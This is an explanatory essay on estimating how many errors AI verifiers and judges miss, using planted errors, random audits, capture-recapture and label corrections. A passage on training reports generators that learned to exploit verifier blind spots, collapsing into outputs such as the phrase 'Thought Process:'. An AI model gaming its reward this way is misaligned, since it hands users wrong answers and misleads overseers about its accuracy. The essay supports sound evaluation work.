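A researcher can create a test case with a known answer for almost any text by planting an error in a correct output. This takes little effort and can show what a verdict depends on. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) altered 720 correct mathematics solutions in several ways and asked three models whether the reasoning was sound. The table shows how many solutions each model accepted.

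| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer, changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the working had no measurable effect. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 usually noticed a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the working contained the same wrong value. Their verdicts therefore depended heavily on whether the working and the answer agreed. (Some of the altered numbers may have been harmless slips, because nobody checked whether later steps used them.)

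A simpler planted error shows how a summary score can hide failures. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) added an extra bracket to programs, which stopped them from running. When 60 percent of the programs had this defect, the published scores imply that the judge still accepted about 59 percent of the broken ones. When all of them had it, the judge credited the generator with solving 91.9 percent of the problems within 32 attempts, although the true figure was zero. With that many attempts, a judge that accepted only 8 percent of broken programs would still credit about 93 percent of the problems, if its mistakes were independent.

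A verifier that misses planted errors has a weakness, but catching them is much weaker evidence that it works. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers with low confidence scores. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers. The system withheld every answer with a planted error that a fixed rule could detect, such as a reference to a table that doesn't exist, and 70 to 90 percent of those with other planted errors. But it withheld only 43.7 percent of GPT-5.1's own wrong answers, compared with 35.7 percent of the correct answers, so it could barely tell natural errors from correct work.

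One reason for the difference is that people plant the errors they have thought of, and often build checks for the same errors. As in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors also tend to be in easier problems, and the surrounding text may contradict them. A natural error in a database answer is more often a valid query that answers a slightly different question, with an explanation that matches the query. But planted errors can be unusually hard to catch if the designer selects them for difficulty, as OpenAI did when training CriticGPT.

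### Auditing accepted claims

The most direct way to estimate how many errors a verifier missed is to have a reliable person check a random sample of the claims it accepted. Suppose a verifier checks 2,000 claims, correctly flags 100 as wrong and accepts the other 1,900. An independent auditor checks 200 of the accepted claims and finds 6 wrong.

1. The share of accepted claims that are wrong is about 6/200, or 3 percent.
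2. The verifier therefore missed about 0.03 × 1,900 = 57 errors.
3. Its recall, the share of all errors that it caught, is about 100/(100 + 57), or 64 percent.

The false acceptance rate is the remaining 36 percent. Six errors are a small basis for an estimate, so the audit should come with a range. A standard choice is the Wilson interval. If an audit of n claims finds a share p wrong, the 95 percent interval is

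[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 6 wrong claims out of 200 audited, the interval runs from 1.4 to 6.4 percent. The verifier missed between 26 and 121 errors, so its recall is between 45 and 79 percent. Auditing 800 claims and finding 24 wrong would narrow the recall range to between 54 and 72 percent.

The auditor's mistakes also affect these estimates. If the auditor wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct claims, about two of the six apparent errors are false alarms. Removing them lowers the estimate of missed errors from 57 to 38 and raises estimated recall to 72 percent. A second person should therefore confirm each error the audit finds, which takes little work because there are so few.

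An audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that the verifier missed nothing. If 1 percent of the accepted claims were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A clean audit of 300 claims therefore allows an error rate of up to about 1 percent, or 19 errors among the 1,900. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which concerns audits of companies that run AI models for others, uses a more general formula:

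N = log η / log(1 − α × d)

N is the number of checks needed, α is the share of items that are wrong, d is the chance that a check recognises a wrong item, and η is the acceptable chance of finding no wrong items. If α is 1 percent, η is 5 percent and the auditor recognises every wrong item (d = 1), N is 298. If the auditor recognises only half of them (d = 0.5), N is 598. The total number of items doesn't appear in the formula, so a service that produces a million claims a day needs the same size of audit as one that produces ten thousand.

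The sample must be random, like the random checks reserved within a verification budget. An auditor who looks mainly at doubtful claims will find a higher error rate than the outputs have overall, and applying that rate to everything would exaggerate the number of errors missed. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, correct for this by grouping the outputs by confidence, sampling at random within each group, and weighting the results by group size.

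Suppose a verifier accepts 1,900 claims, of which 1,700 have high confidence scores and 200 have low ones. An auditor checks 100 claims from each group and finds 2 errors in the high-confidence sample and 10 in the low-confidence sample. The weighted estimate is 0.02 × 1,700 + 0.10 × 200 = 54 missed errors. Pooling the samples would give 12 errors in 200 checks and an estimate of 0.06 × 1,900 = 114. The weighted estimate works even if the confidence scores are inaccurate.

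The auditor's labels can also be used to measure a second model's error rates, so that its verdicts on a much larger set can be corrected:

share correct = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

If a model accepts 85 percent of claims, with a false acceptance rate of 40 percent and a false rejection rate of 10 percent, then (0.85 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 90 percent, of the claims are correct. Estimating accuracy this way rarely saves much human work. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of models on multiple-choice questions, and even under ideal conditions only 6 pairs needed fewer human labels than a random audit, while none did on questions with images. The error rates must also be measured on the generator being audited, because a judge's error rates for one agent do not generally apply to another, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of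 LLM Agents* (2026) warns.

### Overlap between independent checkers

Two checkers can help to estimate how many errors neither of them found. Biologists use the same idea, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to 1896, when Petersen devised it to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord. If one checker finds n₁ errors, the other finds n₂, and n₁₂ of these are the same, the estimated total is

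N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

Suppose two checkers find 30 errors each, with 15 in common. The estimated total is 60. Together they have found 45 different errors, so about 15 remain.

The estimate assumes that the two checkers find errors independently. If the text contained another 40 errors that neither checker could detect, the counts would be the same, and the method would still estimate 15 missed errors when the real number was 55. Language models fit this assumption poorly because they tend to make the same mistakes, as the judges in Kohli's panel did. An estimate based on the overlap between two models is therefore better treated as a rough minimum for the number of errors, provided someone has confirmed that the errors they found are real.

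Small counts also make the estimate sensitive to the choice of formula. If one checker finds five errors and the other finds four, with one in common, the simple formula gives a total of 20, while Webster and Kemp's corrected version gives 28. In software inspection, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four inspectors.

### Errors that are hard to confirm

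An audit also depends on whether the auditor can recognise an error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. The scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes and flagged 5,898 possible errors that it considered important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. Only 618 errors survived this check, and 31.3 percent of the notes contained at least one of them.

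| Type of proposed error | Proposed | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the surviving errors are the ones a reviewer can check. A reviewer can compare a dose with the transcript, but to confirm an omission, they must judge what the note should have contained.

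These percentages show how many proposed errors survived review and are not detection rates, so a low figure could reflect bad proposals or a strict panel. The panel's instructions had a large effect. On a sample of 1,295 proposals, Claude Opus 5 confirmed 9.3 percent when told to refute anything it defensibly could, and 79.0 percent when told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The most frequently confirmed type of error survived eleven times as often as the least frequently confirmed type under the strict panel, but only one and a half times as often under the lenient instructions.

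The panel probably rejected many real errors. Two clinicians judged all 13 of the rejected proposals they saw to be real errors. They also upheld nearly all the errors the panel had confirmed, 20 of 21 for one clinician and 12 of 12 for the other, though clinicians may simply tend to agree with errors that someone has pointed out. When a model reviewed 40 rejected omissions, it attributed 65 percent of the rejections to the omitted fact being unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note, and 25 percent to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note.

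Fox and colleagues also cite a companion study in which AI judges tried to tell faulty notes from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when a note contained added or altered material, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. An audit of a research report could likewise estimate wrong numbers fairly well and missing caveats poorly, so the audit should report recall separately for each type of error.

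### Faulty answer keys

Benchmark labels can be wrong too. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Four models judged the examples, and the researchers inspected 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the benchmark's label and gave a plausible explanation. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous examples, together about 16 percent of the collection. The true share could be higher, because this method misses any wrong label that all four models agreed with.

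Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the verifiers. MiniCheck, the small specialised model, fell from second place to fifth, behind OpenAI's o1 and two open reasoning models that it had previously beaten.

Faulty labels distort a verifier's measured error rate most when the verifier is good. Suppose a benchmark labels 1,000 claims as false, but 67 are actually true. A verifier that accepts every true claim and 5 percent of the false ones will accept those 67 and about 47 of the other 933, or 114 in total. Its measured false acceptance rate is 11 percent, more than twice the real one.

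Replacing human labels with a model's doesn't necessarily solve this. In Venkat and Anjali's database test, a model judged 10.5 percent of the official answers wrong. When they rebuilt the labelling system and ran it again on the same GPT-5.1 answers, measured accuracy rose from 72.9 to 82.6 percent.

### When verdicts become training data

Developers often train a generator by rewarding it for answers that a verifier accepts. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors in this kind of training and conclude that the type of error matters more than how often it occurs.

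Random errors mostly slow learning. In a simplified model, the useful part of the reward is proportional to

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

With error rates of 20 and 10 percent, J is 0.7, so the generator learns at about 70 percent of the normal speed. It learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Real training can tolerate many random errors. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 percent accuracy on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when they reversed 30 percent.

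Errors that a generator can learn to trigger are far more harmful. In an arithmetic experiment, the verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The generator's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct verifier. In another case, an AI judge used as the verifier tended to accept answers that opened like a typical chain of reasoning. After training, 94 percent of the generator's outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:".

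Training can make a rare error common, so a low false acceptance rate before training is little reassurance. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training, and testing the verifier with inputs designed to fool it. However, the evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a generator used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

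Training a generator only on rejected answers leaves the errors that the verifier accepts uncorrected. Rajput and colleagues argue that the error rate among delivered answers therefore can't fall to zero. If the generator starts with error rate q and the verifier has false acceptance rate a, the error rate should settle near q × a, or somewhat lower if fixing the detected errors also fixes some of the others. With q at 30 percent and a at 40 percent, that is about 12 percent.

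Their language models got worse with training, so they could test this only in a simulation with simple classifiers. The true error rate settled at 25 percent, while the verifier measured 4.6 percent. When they audited a random 40 percent of the items and trained on the errors they found, the true rate fell only to 22 percent, because the verifier already judged most of the audited items well. Using four verifiers with independent blind spots lowered it to 14 percent, but real verifiers' blind spots are likely to overlap.
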